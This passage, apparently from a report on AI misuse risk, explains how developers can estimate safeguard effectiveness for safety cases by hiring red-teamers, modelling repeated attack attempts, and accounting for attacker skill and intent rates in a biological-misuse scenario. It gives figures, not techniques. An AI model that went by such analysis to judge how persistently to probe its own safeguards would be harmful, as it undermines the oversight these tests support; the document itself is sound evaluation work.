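A developer could assume that somebody will try to misuse the system and estimate only how often the safeguards would stop them. To do this, the developer can hire people to try to get past the safeguards and measure how often they succeed. The estimate can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This approach follows JASON's advice to work on testable pieces and resembles the National Research Council's proposal to leave out attack frequency. If two safeguards cost the same and have the same side effects, the developer can choose the more effective one without knowing how many attackers there are.

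The developer still needs to assume how many times an attacker will try. If a safeguard stops 99% of tries and each try is independent, someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through, and someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. Closing the account after ten tries would reduce the 63% to about 10%, if the person couldn't open another. In practice, tries are unlikely to be independent, because a person who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly, while one who doesn't may fail every time. Tests with persistent attackers can measure this, so the number of tries per attacker is easier to estimate than the number of attackers.

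The result also depends on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. In Righetti's AI scenario, a safeguard that completely blocked the system's help in the laboratory would reduce science graduates' chance of success there by 91% (from 11% to 1%) but biology PhDs' by only half. A developer who assumed a graduate attacker would therefore report a much more effective safeguard than one who assumed a PhD. To combine the two results into an overall reduction in risk, the developer would need to know how many people in each group are likely to try, which depends on the intent rate.

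The number of attackers matters again when the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the safeguards prevent 95% of the added risk in Righetti's main scenario, the remaining 5% amounts to about one extra epidemic every 2,200 years at his intent rates, or one every 67,000 years if intent is 30 times lower. The developer's tests of the safeguards would give the same result in both cases.
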